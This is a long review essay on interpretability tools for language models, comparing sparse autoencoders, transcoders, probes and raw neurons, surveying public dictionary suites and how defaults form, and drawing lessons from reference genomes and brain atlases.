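A linear probe takes much less compute than an SAE. It is a weighted sum of a model's raw activations, with weights fitted to labeled examples of whatever researchers want to detect. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could do better at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, especially in prompts unlike the training examples. A detector built from a few meaningful SAE latents did worse than a linear probe on these unfamiliar prompts, although the probe might be expected to cope less well because it can use any accidental pattern. The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority as a result of this and parallel work.

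Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which used 113 classification tasks. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets. To test whether they added anything to simpler methods, the researchers built ensembles that could choose between SAE probes and other probes. These did not consistently beat ensembles without SAEs.

The same researchers had wanted SAEs to win, but in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline. They also warn that better reconstruction may not lead to better performance on practical tasks, which matches the results from *SAEBench*.

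These experiments don't show that probes can replace SAEs. A probe needs labeled examples, so someone must already suspect that the model represents a concept, such as deception, before fitting a probe for it. An SAE produces its list of concepts without labels. The hypothesis that detectors generalize better when they depend on a few understandable concepts may also be wrong, whichever tool finds the concepts. In that case, the result would be evidence against this use of interpretability more than against SAEs.

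The evidence is less settled on steering, which means changing a model's behavior by changing its activations. The paper on AxBench, a steering benchmark, reported that even simple baselines outperform SAEs, but a later paper responded that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. This account comes from an adviser to two of the AxBench researchers, in *Methodological disaster zone*.

These probing results all date from early 2025 and used the SAEs available then, so they are weak evidence about the best tools of late 2026. Their lesson about baselines has held up better, and later work has applied it to a baseline that requires no training.

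### The network's own neurons

Each neuron in an MLP responds to a direction in the MLP's input and adds a direction to the MLP's output, so it formally plays the same role as a transcoder latent. But few researchers had run the new tests on neurons.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared decomposition methods on five models using the tests from *SAEBench*, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. The table gives two of the scores for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

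| Parts | Absorption (lower is better) | Sparse probing (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.087 | 0.846 |
| Transcoder latents | 0.025 | 0.854 |
| All neurons | 0.000 | 0.827 |
| Only the 10 most active neurons | 0.000 | 0.768 |
| An untrained network | 0.007 | 0.798 |

The neurons' average probing score came within 0.02 of the SAE's, a gap much smaller than the spread of about 0.16 around each average. In Llama 3.1 8B the gap was only 0.003. People who examined both by hand also found meaningful concepts about as easily among neurons as among SAE latents.

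The comparison favors neurons in one way, because it uses all of them instead of a sparse set, and an explanation that involves thousands of neurons at once isn't much use to a person. With only the ten most active neurons, the probing score fell, and the neurons accounted for 16% of the variation in the MLP's output, compared with 70% for the SAE.

More troublingly, the untrained network in the last row of the table had a better absorption score than the SAE and a better probing score than the ten most active neurons of the trained model. A method can evidently have low absorption without finding meaningful parts, and even an untrained network can get a probing score near 0.8. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem with automatic descriptions.

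Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder latents have no close counterpart among the neurons. They worried that transcoders might be creating new features instead of finding the ones in the MLP. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many latents are close copies of neurons. They counted a latent as a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads and writes both match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7.

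The two findings are compatible because the copies are a minority of the dictionary but activate far more often than other latents. In the late layers of Gemma models, neuron features made up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest, and accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all latent activations. Many early layers had hardly any neuron features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested which latents imitate what the MLP does. They measured how a small change to the input would change the output, for both the MLP and the transcoder, and scored how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning a match. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, and so did the neuron features alone. All the other latents together scored about 0.05. Neuron features also made up most of the latents that recurred across training seeds.

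Transcoders still had clear advantages. They reconstructed the MLP's output better, and their latents remained interpretable at weaker activations, where neurons often respond to several things. They were also much better at capturing very specific concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers checked whether the latent or neuron selected for each phrase was most active on text containing that phrase. This was true of transcoder latents for 75.6% of phrases and of neurons for almost none.

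The neurons, however, scored 0.988 out of 1 for the same phrases on the usual probing measure. A neuron can score high if it is slightly more active on a phrase than on other text, even when something else activates it most strongly.

Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model itself represents the extra concepts that transcoders find. Their case that neurons are enough is also limited, because they tested mostly dense base models, used no systematic human ratings, and measured only the effects of small changes. Training choices also affect the number of neuron features. When they started a transcoder's latents at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share that ended up at least loosely aligned with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%.

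Neurons have an advantage as a shared vocabulary that none of these scores measure. Everyone who has the model can identify neuron 1,938 in layer 20 without a published dictionary or a matching procedure. If the two groups studying deception traced some of their latents to the same neurons, they could compare those latents directly. This wouldn't help with latents that correspond to no neuron, which may include those for the most specific concepts.

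### How well can a partly random dictionary score?

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an SAE can score well without learning meaningful directions. The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, made from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

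When all the directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variation but found almost none of the true directions (one found three out of 3,200). The fourth, the TopK SAE, found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. The TopK SAE found 43% of the directions, while the others found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

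Nobody has a list of true directions for a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built deliberately handicapped SAEs and compared their scores with those of normal ones. They used three handicaps:

- *Frozen decoder*: the dictionary directions are random and never change, although the encoder can still learn when to use them.
- *Frozen encoder*: the directions that determine when latents activate are random, although the decoder and the activation thresholds can learn.
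- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each dictionary direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction has to stay at or above 0.8.

All of these were trained on Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens. On average, the soft-frozen SAEs scored close to normal SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

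The soft-frozen SAE is less random than it sounds, however. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction leaves room for a learned component of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Suppose the model uses some particular direction. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Training could then turn that latent towards the target until the cosine reached

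$$0.8 \times 0.09 + 0.6 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.09^2} \approx 0.67$$

This is just below the 0.7 that many researchers accept as a match between two latents. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn quite a lot about the model's directions, so its good scores are only weak evidence that the tests are useless.

The fully frozen versions are a better check, and they show that some tests distinguish learned from random directions better than others. Freezing the decoder cut the explained variation from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design and the RAVEL score from about 0.73 to around 0.6 in another. Both drops are smaller than one might hope, but sparse probing barely separates the two. At one sparsity setting, the SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70 on sparse probing, the same as the normal SAE. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track a concept like sentiment by chance, and the test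 selects those.

Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They suggest that new designs should have to beat the frozen versions by a wide margin. That would be a useful reporting rule, and it would also apply to transcoders and crosscoders, for which they haven't run the experiment.

### Every design misses some concepts

TopK's strong results on the artificial data may not justify making it the standard, because those data consisted of single directions and real concepts may have other shapes. The most direct experimental case against a universal design is *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which argues that every SAE design works only for concepts arranged in certain ways, and that different designs miss different concepts.

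The argument starts from the set of inputs that can activate a latent. In an SAE with the original L1 penalty, a latent is active when

$$w \cdot x + b > 0$$

where $w$ is its encoder direction and $b$ its bias. In two dimensions this condition draws a straight line across the plane, and the latent is active everywhere on one side. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a cut-off for each latent, have the same limitation. Such a latent can isolate a concept only if a straight line can separate it from all the others.

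To see what happens when no line can, imagine six concepts, each a tight cluster of equally many points. Five form a ring around zero and the sixth is in the middle. Any line that has the middle cluster on one side also leaves at least two of the ring's clusters on that side. The best latent for the middle concept is then active on three clusters. It catches every example of the concept (a recall of 1), but only a third of its activations are correct (a precision of 1/3). The $F_1$ score, which combines the two, is

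$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{3} \times 1}{\frac{1}{3} + 1} = 0.5$$

More training or a larger dictionary won't improve this latent, because the shape of the region it responds to is fixed.

Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on clusters at different distances from zero in a plane. The L1 and JumpReLU SAEs reached a perfect score of 1 for a distant cluster that a line could separate from the others, but never scored above 0.5 at any sparsity for a cluster near zero. Even the full pattern of active latents did not distinguish the cluster near zero from two others.

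TopK SAEs have more flexible regions but fail for a different reason. They use the same number of latents for every input, but some concepts need more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues created five concepts that occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained at least 80% of a concept's variation only when $k$ was larger than the concept's number of dimensions, so a $k$ of 8 was enough for only the smallest concept. The L1 and JumpReLU SAEs did much better on this test because they could use more latents for the larger concepts.

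So the designs that failed the first test did well on the second, and TopK struggled with both. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that real models have such concepts. Earlier researchers found that language models represent the days of the week as a circle in a plane, whereas truth can lie along a single direction. Refusing a request seems to involve several directions.

They then built SpaDE, an SAE meant to handle both problems. Each latent has a reference point and activates for inputs close to it, and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. It also isolated parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and had the most specific latents for ten kinds of images in a vision model.

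Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is a universal design. It works for concepts that are far apart, but it can split a concept into overly narrow pieces and has been tested only on concepts that exclude one another. They didn't try it on a large language model. Their experiments show that the popular designs aren't interchangeable, but leave open whether a future design could cover every concept that matters.

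Choosing one design in advance is also circular. To pick the right SAE, researchers would need to know how the model arranges its concepts, which is part of what they want to learn from the SAE. Running two designs that miss different kinds of concepts partly solves this problem. If only one of them finds a concept, researchers know where to look more closely.

### What the shared tests made possible

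Most of the evidence against adopting a single method exists because researchers had already standardized other things, such as tools and tests. Ye and colleagues ran the shared tests on public SAEs for several models and on neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski needed public transcoders from several developers to show that their result wasn't specific to one developer's transcoders. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B as Karvonen and colleagues, with the same open-source library. If every group had used private tools and tests, defenders of SAEs could have blamed each bad result on poor training.

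Common tests can also favor one method over others, and those in *SAEBench* suit SAEs best. The transcoder comparison had to leave out the tests of unlearning and concept removal, because these require the latents to contain all the information at a given position in the residual stream. None of these comparisons includes weight-based methods. Those methods decompose a network into pieces of weight matrices, so researchers would first have to define what it means for such a piece to "detect" sentiment.

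A design can also win because its developers had the test's target in mind. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to keep broad latents intact, which is what the absorption test checks. This doesn't make their success fake, since absorption is a real problem. But the test looks for it mainly in latents for the first letters of words, and doing well there is only indirect evidence about a latent for secrecy. Karvonen and a co-author, Neel Nanda, also helped to develop Matryoshka SAEs. (An older design that Karvonen worked on did poorly at reconstruction, so the suite hardly favors everything its makers built.)

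Practical requirements narrow the tests further. Karvonen and colleagues wanted the evaluations to run automatically and take no more than one or two hours per SAE, which made the suite easy for other groups to adopt. They acknowledge that these requirements exclude the slow manual investigation that researchers often find most informative. The requirements also limit most of the concept tests to subjects with plenty of labeled examples, such as professions and product categories.

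The risk grows once researchers design tools around the scores. The results for two-word phrases and frozen dictionaries both showed that a method can get a high probing score without finding a latent that represents the concept, so researchers could raise that score for years without finding better latents. They could easily include untrained networks, frozen dictionaries and the model's own neurons in every comparison, which would expose at least some of the cases where scores rise but the latents don't improve. New tests would also help if some come from people who work on transcoders or weight-based methods.

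## Which dictionaries have been released and how they became defaults

Ye and colleagues compared a network's own neurons with SAEs that other groups had published. They reported no transcoder scores for Llama 3.1 8B because they knew of no public transcoders for that model. Which dictionaries have been published therefore affects which methods researchers compare, and on which models. No committee has chosen a standard dictionary, but some have become defaults, and the record of releases shows roughly how.

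### Five public suites

Google DeepMind published the first large open suite, Gemma Scope, in 2024. Later that year, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) introduced 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. Two suites for Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the Qwen team's suite, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* describes Qwen3-Instruct SAE, from another group at Alibaba. In the table, "three sites" means the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

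| Suite | Models | Tools and sites | SAE design | Latents per SAE | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | SAEs on three sites (27B: residual stream only); transcoders for 2B | JumpReLU | 16K to 1M | Private |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | SAEs on three sites; transcoders | TopK | 32K, 128K | Public (SlimPajama) |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | SAEs on three sites; transcoders; crosscoders; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B | JumpReLU | 16K to 1M | Private; public prompts for the chat versions |
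| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | SAEs on the residual stream | TopK | 32K to 128K | Private |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat | SAEs on three sites (8B: residual stream, nine layers) | JumpReLU | 16K, 65K | Public (FineWeb-Edu) |

Every suite includes SAEs for the residual stream, and Qwen-Scope includes only these. None includes weight-based decompositions. A researcher using only these suites to study one question across Gemma, Llama and Qwen models would have to use SAEs. Transcoders for some Qwen models are available elsewhere, and the study of secret-keeping in Qwen3-4B relied on them. There are also smaller releases. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes one that covers a larger model than any in the table.

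The two Alibaba suites show that the field is far from a common recipe. Their papers appeared about a month apart, in May and June 2026, and both cover Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen-Scope's SAEs for the base version have 32K latents, with 50 or 100 active at a time. The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs for the chat version have 16K or 65K latents, with a target L0 of 80 or 160. The designs and training text also differ. The second group made several of these choices deliberately, and lists the chat models, public data and extra sites as advantages over Qwen-Scope. These choices make sense for coverage, but if the two suites led to different conclusions about Qwen3-1.7B, nobody could tell which of the differences was responsible.

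Only two of the suites were trained on public text, so outsiders can't retrain the others on the same data to see which latents reappear. But public text may not resemble the conversations a chat model handles. The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs, for example, are supposed to describe chat models but were trained on educational web pages. To train SAEs for their chat models, McDougall and colleagues took users' prompts from two public datasets and had Gemma write the replies, which is closer to how people use such a model.

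Nobody seems to keep a reliable catalogue of released dictionaries. The comparison table in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* lists transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B, which Ye and colleagues believed didn't exist. The release's total of 256 dictionaries supports the table, since it matches 32 layers with four dictionaries per layer at each of two widths, while three per layer would give only 192. But the same table omits the largest dictionaries in both Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. A file format with a few required fields would prevent most of these ordinary slips.

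### What a suite costs

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. The storage is so large because an SAE learns from billions of activations. Many of the SAEs in the first Gemma Scope learned from 8 billion tokens. Gemma 2 9B holds 3,584 numbers per token in its residual stream, and the team stored each number in four bytes, so one site in one layer needs

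$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

or about 115 terabytes. The model has 42 layers with three sites each, which brings the total to roughly 14 petabytes for one model. *Gemma Scope* reports about 20 pebibytes for the whole suite, around a fifth of what its successor needed, and over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3.

The Gemma Scope team calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days still typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again. Several training runs can also read the same stored data at once. A laboratory that has already paid for the activations can therefore add another width or seed for much less than an outsider would pay for a first dictionary. In the formal models, high setup costs were a reason to concentrate on one method. Here, the laboratory that built the last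 suite has the lowest setup costs, so it can also provide variety most cheaply.

Smaller groups can train smaller suites. Qwen3-Instruct SAE used 14 Nvidia H20 chips and 5 to 9 billion tokens per model. It saved money partly by offering fewer choices, with only one width and one target L0 for the Qwen3-4B SAEs.

The two imagined groups were studying deception in Qwen3-4B. Qwen-Scope doesn't cover that model, so the group using SAEs would depend on Qwen3-Instruct SAE, whose makers promised in June 2026 to release the weights "in the coming months". Until they do, the group would have to train its own dictionary or switch to a model that already has one. Switching takes much less work, so a few models with good dictionaries probably attract studies that could have used others.

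### How one setting becomes the default

Gemma Scope's main release contains over 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different L0s. Someone who has chosen a layer, a site and a width therefore still has about five versions to pick from, usually without a strong reason to prefer one.

The SAELens library lets users load a dictionary without choosing its sparsity. The sample code on the download page for Google's residual-stream SAEs, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, loads "layer_0/width_16k/canonical", where "canonical" selects the version whose average L0 is closest to 100. A file in SAELens specifies which dictionary each canonical name refers to, so everyone who uses the name gets the same one.

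Ye and colleagues loaded their Gemma SAEs this way. They explain that these versions "are believed to be reasonably useful" and refer readers to Google's download pages. Google writes only that it expects them to be reasonably useful for most tasks, so the paper's wording makes Google's expectation sound more like a widely held view. Anyone who wants to compare results with the paper now has a good reason to load the same files, whatever they think of an L0 of 100.

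Transcoders had no such tag at the time, and the version of SAELens that Ye and colleagues used couldn't load them. The researchers applied the same rule by hand and printed the 26 file names, one for each layer, with L0s from 70 to 117. This was only a nuisance for experienced researchers, but it might lead a student with one free afternoon and no strong preference between SAEs and transcoders to choose SAEs.

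The "canonical" tag has nothing to do with the canonical units that Leask and colleagues looked for, but a newcomer who has heard of those units could easily think the tag means they have been found.

There is no sign that an L0 of 100 was a bad choice, and it falls within the range that Karvonen and colleagues later found to be a reasonable compromise. But the choice of L0 affects which latents a dictionary contains. If a concept gets a clean latent only at an L0 of 30, everyone who relies on the tag will miss it.

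Google's recommendation has since changed. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262K latents and an L0 of 30 to 60 for most people looking for latents connected with a behavior. For tracing circuits, it recommends transcoders with skip connections, possibly with only 16K latents because larger ones take more compute to analyze. The download page for one of the chat models, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, suggests 64K or 256K latents, but its sample code loads an SAE with 16K latents and the lowest L0. The code also requests layer 12, which isn't one of the four layers in that folder and was probably copied from another page. Users who correct only the layer number will load an SAE that neither page recommends.

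A group that repeats a Gemma 2 finding on Gemma 3, using the recommended SAE settings for each, changes the model, the L0, the training method and usually the width. The training method changes because the newer SAEs use a version of the Matryoshka technique. If the latents for deception then look different, the group will have trouble finding out why.

Gemma Scope 2 gives users ways to check their results. It contains four kinds of tool and, for selected layers, extra dictionaries trained from other seeds, though only for one combination of width and L0 in each set. But all the tools use JumpReLU, so they may share the difficulty that Hindupur and colleagues found with concepts that no straight line can separate from the rest.

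To save computing time, McDougall and colleagues also started the tools that span several layers with latents copied from the finished single-layer tools, rather than with random directions. They skipped near-duplicates from later layers. In the crosscoder they tracked, the latents stayed fairly close to where they had started. So when a crosscoder and an SAE from this suite agree about a latent, some of that agreement existed before the crosscoder was trained.

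Users can also load alternatives to the default dictionaries through SAELens. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* offers them for two Gemma 2 models and one Gemma 3 model, and users load them with the same line of code and a different name. But Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) show in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that someone can alter a published dictionary, so users should check where the ones they download came from.

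Defaults also influence people who train their own dictionaries. Qwen3-Instruct SAE uses JumpReLU partly because it had worked well in Gemma Scope. It also follows Gemma Scope in training on three sites per layer, copies one of its technical training settings exactly, and evaluates the results with similar measures. Compatibility didn't require any of this, since the two sets of dictionaries are for different models. Reusing a method that has worked before is reasonable for one project, but other designs could go untried if every project does the same.

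### Numbered latents and machine-written labels

Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each latent in many published dictionaries, hosts the closest thing the field has to a shared vocabulary. On the page for a suite of dictionaries, such as *Llama Scope*, visitors can look up a latent by layer and number or search the explanations for a word like "secrecy".

Gemma Scope alone has more than 30 million latents, far too many for people to describe by hand, so language models write the labels. *Qwen-Scope* sets out the usual procedure:

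1. Collect passages of text on which the latent is strongly active.
2. Give them to a capable language model and ask what they have in common.
3. Use its short answer as the label.

McDougall and colleagues checked labels with an automated interpretability test like the one in *SAEBench*. A label that passes summarizes the text that activates the latent reasonably well, but it may still describe poorly what the latent does inside the model.

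Qwen3-Instruct SAE found a refusal latent in Qwen3-4B using one harmful request, for instructions on hacking into a computer, and a reply that refused it. It tested the latents that were active on at least five tokens of the reply and kept the most effective, number 6848 in layer 19. On one set of test prompts, turning this latent up raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused from 69% to 95%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 3% to 52%. Given how the latent was found, "refuses harmful requests" would have been a natural label, but it would have left out the effect on harmless requests.

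In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal latent is number 10661 in layer 18. The same researchers trained this dictionary and the larger model's with nearly the same recipe, but they still had to search for the refusal latent again, because a latent's number is only its position in one dictionary.

When somebody retrains a dictionary on the same model, the labels for its latents don't carry over automatically. Somebody has to match the old latents to the new ones, then label the new latents that have no match.

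A new model makes this harder still, because researchers usually match latents by the angle between their directions. Qwen3-1.7B's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions and Qwen3-8B's has 4,096, so the angle between their latents is undefined. Researchers could calculate an angle between latents from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B, which also has 2,048 dimensions, but it would mean very little because a given dimension needn't represent the same thing in both models.

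A model can get its own dictionaries even when a closely related model already has them. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training in reasoning. A Fudan University team made Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B and a separate suite for the DeepSeek model, which has its own entry and numbering on Neuronpedia as *Llama Scope R1*.

McDougall and colleagues partly solved this problem by starting each SAE for a Gemma 3 chat model from the finished SAE for the base model and training it a little further. Latent 4,000 in the chat dictionary therefore began as latent 4,000 in the base dictionary, and earlier work at Google DeepMind suggested that this kind of further training preserves most latents. A group could reuse the base labels as a first guess, but it would have to check the important ones because the extra training can change a latent. The method also works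 only when the two models are closely related.

Example texts are easier to reuse across dictionaries than latent numbers. *Qwen-Scope* describes a search that starts from two sets of texts, one that strongly shows a property and one that doesn't, and looks for the latents whose average activity differs most between them. Anyone can run the same texts through another dictionary, another model or a transcoder. A vocabulary could define "concealing a password" by such a pair of sets and record the matching latents separately for each dictionary. When a laboratory released a new model, the definition would still apply, and people would have to redo only the list of matches. The search can fail if the dictionary has no single latent for the concept.

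### Signs of lock-in and signs of exit

If researchers keep using a dictionary or method because others do, usage counts should show it. But nobody appears to have published a count of how many papers use each suite, train their own dictionaries, or repeat a finding with a second method. Download figures wouldn't settle the question, because one automated script can fetch the same file hundreds of times. The evidence below is therefore indirect, and reasonable people could weigh it differently.

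The choice of models looks the most like lock-in. Karvonen and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all ran experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from 2024. The first three groups trained their own SAEs, so they didn't need Google's, but using the same model let them compare their results with earlier ones. Gemma 2 2B is also open and takes little compute to run, so its dictionaries don't fully explain its popularity.

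ARENA, a training course for people who want to work on AI safety, had used dictionaries from the first Gemma Scope, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the course will replace them with the new ones. Students will therefore keep learning on Google's dictionaries. But if a course can replace its dictionaries soon after a release, they can't be very hard to replace. Rewriting the course around another method would be a bigger job.

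The SAE has become the standard interface in the software, so other methods have to be adapted to it. To run the *SAEBench* tests on a network's own neurons, Ye and colleagues wrote code that made each MLP look like an SAE. An "encode" step returned the neuron activations, and a "decode" step turned them into the MLP's output. Weight-based methods are harder to adapt in this way, so their developers would have more work to do before they could enter the comparison.

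There are also signs that researchers can move away from SAEs without much trouble. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the leading supplier of dictionaries, lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research in 2025 and then released the largest suite so far. McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited" about research into new SAE architectures and more interested in practical uses and large-scale circuit analysis. They also list how SAEs perform against simple baselines as an open problem. Even if this suite is the team's last, it may keep other researchers using SAEs for longer, since they now have free dictionaries for ten more models.

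Neuronpedia has added tools as its users' interests have changed. In 2025 its menu listed Circuit Tracer as new. This tool shows which latents, usually from transcoders, contributed to a model's output on a given prompt and how they influenced one another, leaving out those that contributed little. By 2026 the menu on Neuronpedia's *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K*, a page for one of the Llama SAEs, also listed two methods that don't need a dictionary of latents: natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in sentences. In this field, a "lens" usually means a method that translates an activation into the output words it makes more likely.

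The same website can thus help people switch methods, so it creates less lock-in than the typewriter keyboard did. Adding a tool to the site's menu takes little work, though, and doesn't show that anyone uses it. The rise of Circuit Tracer seems more significant because it gave transcoders a dedicated tool. As with Arthur's two spinning machines, researchers now have one usual tool for finding latents and another for tracing them.

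The strongest sign that labs are not all abandoning SAEs comes from Alibaba, whose Qwen team published SAEs in 2026 and used them in developing models. In one case, a model given an English prompt began mixing Chinese into its answer. The team found a highly active latent for Chinese text, and turning it down kept the answer in English. *Qwen-Scope* also describes using latents to separate toxic from harmless text, to choose what safety examples to write, and to discourage unwanted language-switching during fine-tuning.

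If that practice spreads, it could create stronger lock-in than any seen in research so far. A researcher who changes dictionaries has to repeat some experiments, but a company whose data filters and training signals depend on particular numbered latents would have to find each one in the new dictionary and then check that its models still came out the same.

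## What happened in other sciences that adopted a standard or kept several

Large public collections of dictionaries have existed for only about two years, which is too short a time to judge the long-term drawbacks of a standard. Other fields have more experience. Geneticists have worked from a shared reference genome for over 20 years, and brain-imaging researchers have many competing maps of the brain. Some scientists have given dozens of teams the same dataset to see whether the teams reach the same conclusion, and machine-learning researchers have tested their models on a few popular datasets.

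Each case matches a level at which interpretability could standardize. The genome is a reference artifact, brain maps supply a vocabulary, the experiments with many teams concern method, and the popular datasets serve as tests. Interpretability researchers can learn from these cases how standards fail and how people repair them, but not whether SAEs are better than transcoders. The sample is also biased, because a standard looks like a success when nobody has noticed what was lost by adopting it.

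### A reference genome that left things out

The most common sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments. Software finds where each fragment fits best on a reference genome and lists the differences, called variants. Two laboratories using the same reference genome therefore mean the same place when they report a variant at the same position on chromosome 7. The two imagined groups studying deception in Qwen3-4B have no comparable shared reference for their findings.

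The usual reference genome, GRCh38, is a blend of DNA from several people, so it matches nobody's genome, as *Semi-automated assembly of high-quality diploid human reference genomes* (2022) points out. *A draft human pangenome reference* (Liao, Asri and colleagues, 2023) reports that 210 million of its base pairs (the letters of DNA), or 6.7% of the total, are gaps or computer-simulated sequence. GRCh38 also contains errors, such as a false duplication on the short arm of chromosome 21, described in *Genomic variant benchmark* (2023). Because of this duplication, software can match a DNA fragment equally well to two places when it came from only one.

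The worst problem is DNA that some people have and the reference lacks. A fragment of such DNA has no correct match in the reference, so the software discards it or puts it in the wrong place. Liao and colleagues call this the streetlamp effect, because researchers can search only the DNA that the reference covers. They note that studies that matched short fragments to the reference missed more than two-thirds of structural variants, which are differences of at least 50 base pairs. A structural variant is more likely than a single-letter change to affect how a gene works.

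*Beyond the Human Genome Project* (2024) recounts how Sherman and colleagues examined DNA from 910 people of African ancestry in the Americas and found nearly 300 million base pairs that were absent from the reference genome, GRCh38. To discover this DNA, researchers had to look at people's DNA without assuming that the reference was complete, because using the reference more carefully would not have revealed it.

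Liao and colleagues then assembled the genomes of 47 people from around the world, using longer fragments that can be joined without a reference. Their draft pangenome, a reference built from many people's genomes, added 119 million base pairs and 1,115 gene duplications to GRCh38. Using it to analyze ordinary short fragments reduced errors in finding small variants by 34% and increased the number of structural variants found in each copy of a person's genome by 104%. Much of this information was already in the cheap short-fragment data, but was hard to detect with the old reference.

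The old reference also affected the check of the pangenome's accuracy. Liao and colleagues compared the pangenome's small variants with lists made by methods that relied on GRCh38. Variants missing from those lists counted as errors, but on average 89% of them had support from at least five of the original DNA fragments, so most were probably real variants that the older methods had missed. Interpretability researchers should expect a similar problem if they judge a new decomposition by its agreement with labels from an old dictionary.

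Geneticists fixed this while keeping their old coordinates. The pangenome is a graph that stores each shared stretch of DNA once, and every genome is a path through it. GRCh38 is one of the paths, so researchers can still give a new finding's position in the old coordinates. Researchers who release a new dictionary could similarly publish a list linking its latents to those in the dictionary it replaces.

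Liao and colleagues used three methods to build the graph from the same genomes, and these put 90, 86 and 55 million base pairs of new sequence in the structural variants. They saw having three versions as an advantage, because a variant is more credible when it appears in graphs built by different methods. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* (2026) reports that the project's May 2025 release included over 200 people and that the project plans to include 350 by mid-2026.

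An important limit on the comparison with interpretability is that researchers dispute whether a neural network has one correct set of parts. A person's DNA has a sequence, so if two laboratories disagree about it, at least one is wrong, and further sequencing can show which.

Genomes also overlap far more than SAE dictionaries do. Liao and colleagues found a median of 99% of the known protein-coding genes in each new assembly, whereas only about 30% to 75% of an SAE's latents recur when researchers retrain it on the same network with another seed. Additional genomes also soon contribute less new DNA. The second genome added about 23 million base pairs that Liao and colleagues could align confidently, and the last added about 0.64 million. Paulo and Belrose, by contrast, were still finding many new latents by the ninth time they trained an SAE.

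The success of shared coordinates in genetics is weak evidence that a shared dictionary would work as well in interpretability. The streetlamp effect applies more readily, because it doesn't require one true list of parts. A researcher who studies a network through only one dictionary will have trouble noticing a concept that the dictionary lacks. SAEs have an advantage here, because their reconstruction error roughly indicates how much they miss, though not what they miss.

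### Several maps of the same brain

A brain scan can record activity at hundreds of thousands of points. To make this manageable, researchers group the points into a few hundred to about a thousand regions. Neuroscientists have published many such sets of regions, called atlases or parcellations. *Inter-subject and inter-parcellation variability of resting-state whole-brain dynamical modeling* (2021) says that a unified parcellation could make studies easier to compare, but that researchers still debate how to draw one.

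Many studies measure functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity in two brain regions rises and falls together. According to *Benchmarking resting state fMRI connectivity pipelines for classification* (2026), changing the atlas can change these measurements drastically. Large regions can hide connections that involve only part of a region, while very small ones can add noise that looks like a connection. A similar problem arises when comparing small and large SAEs.

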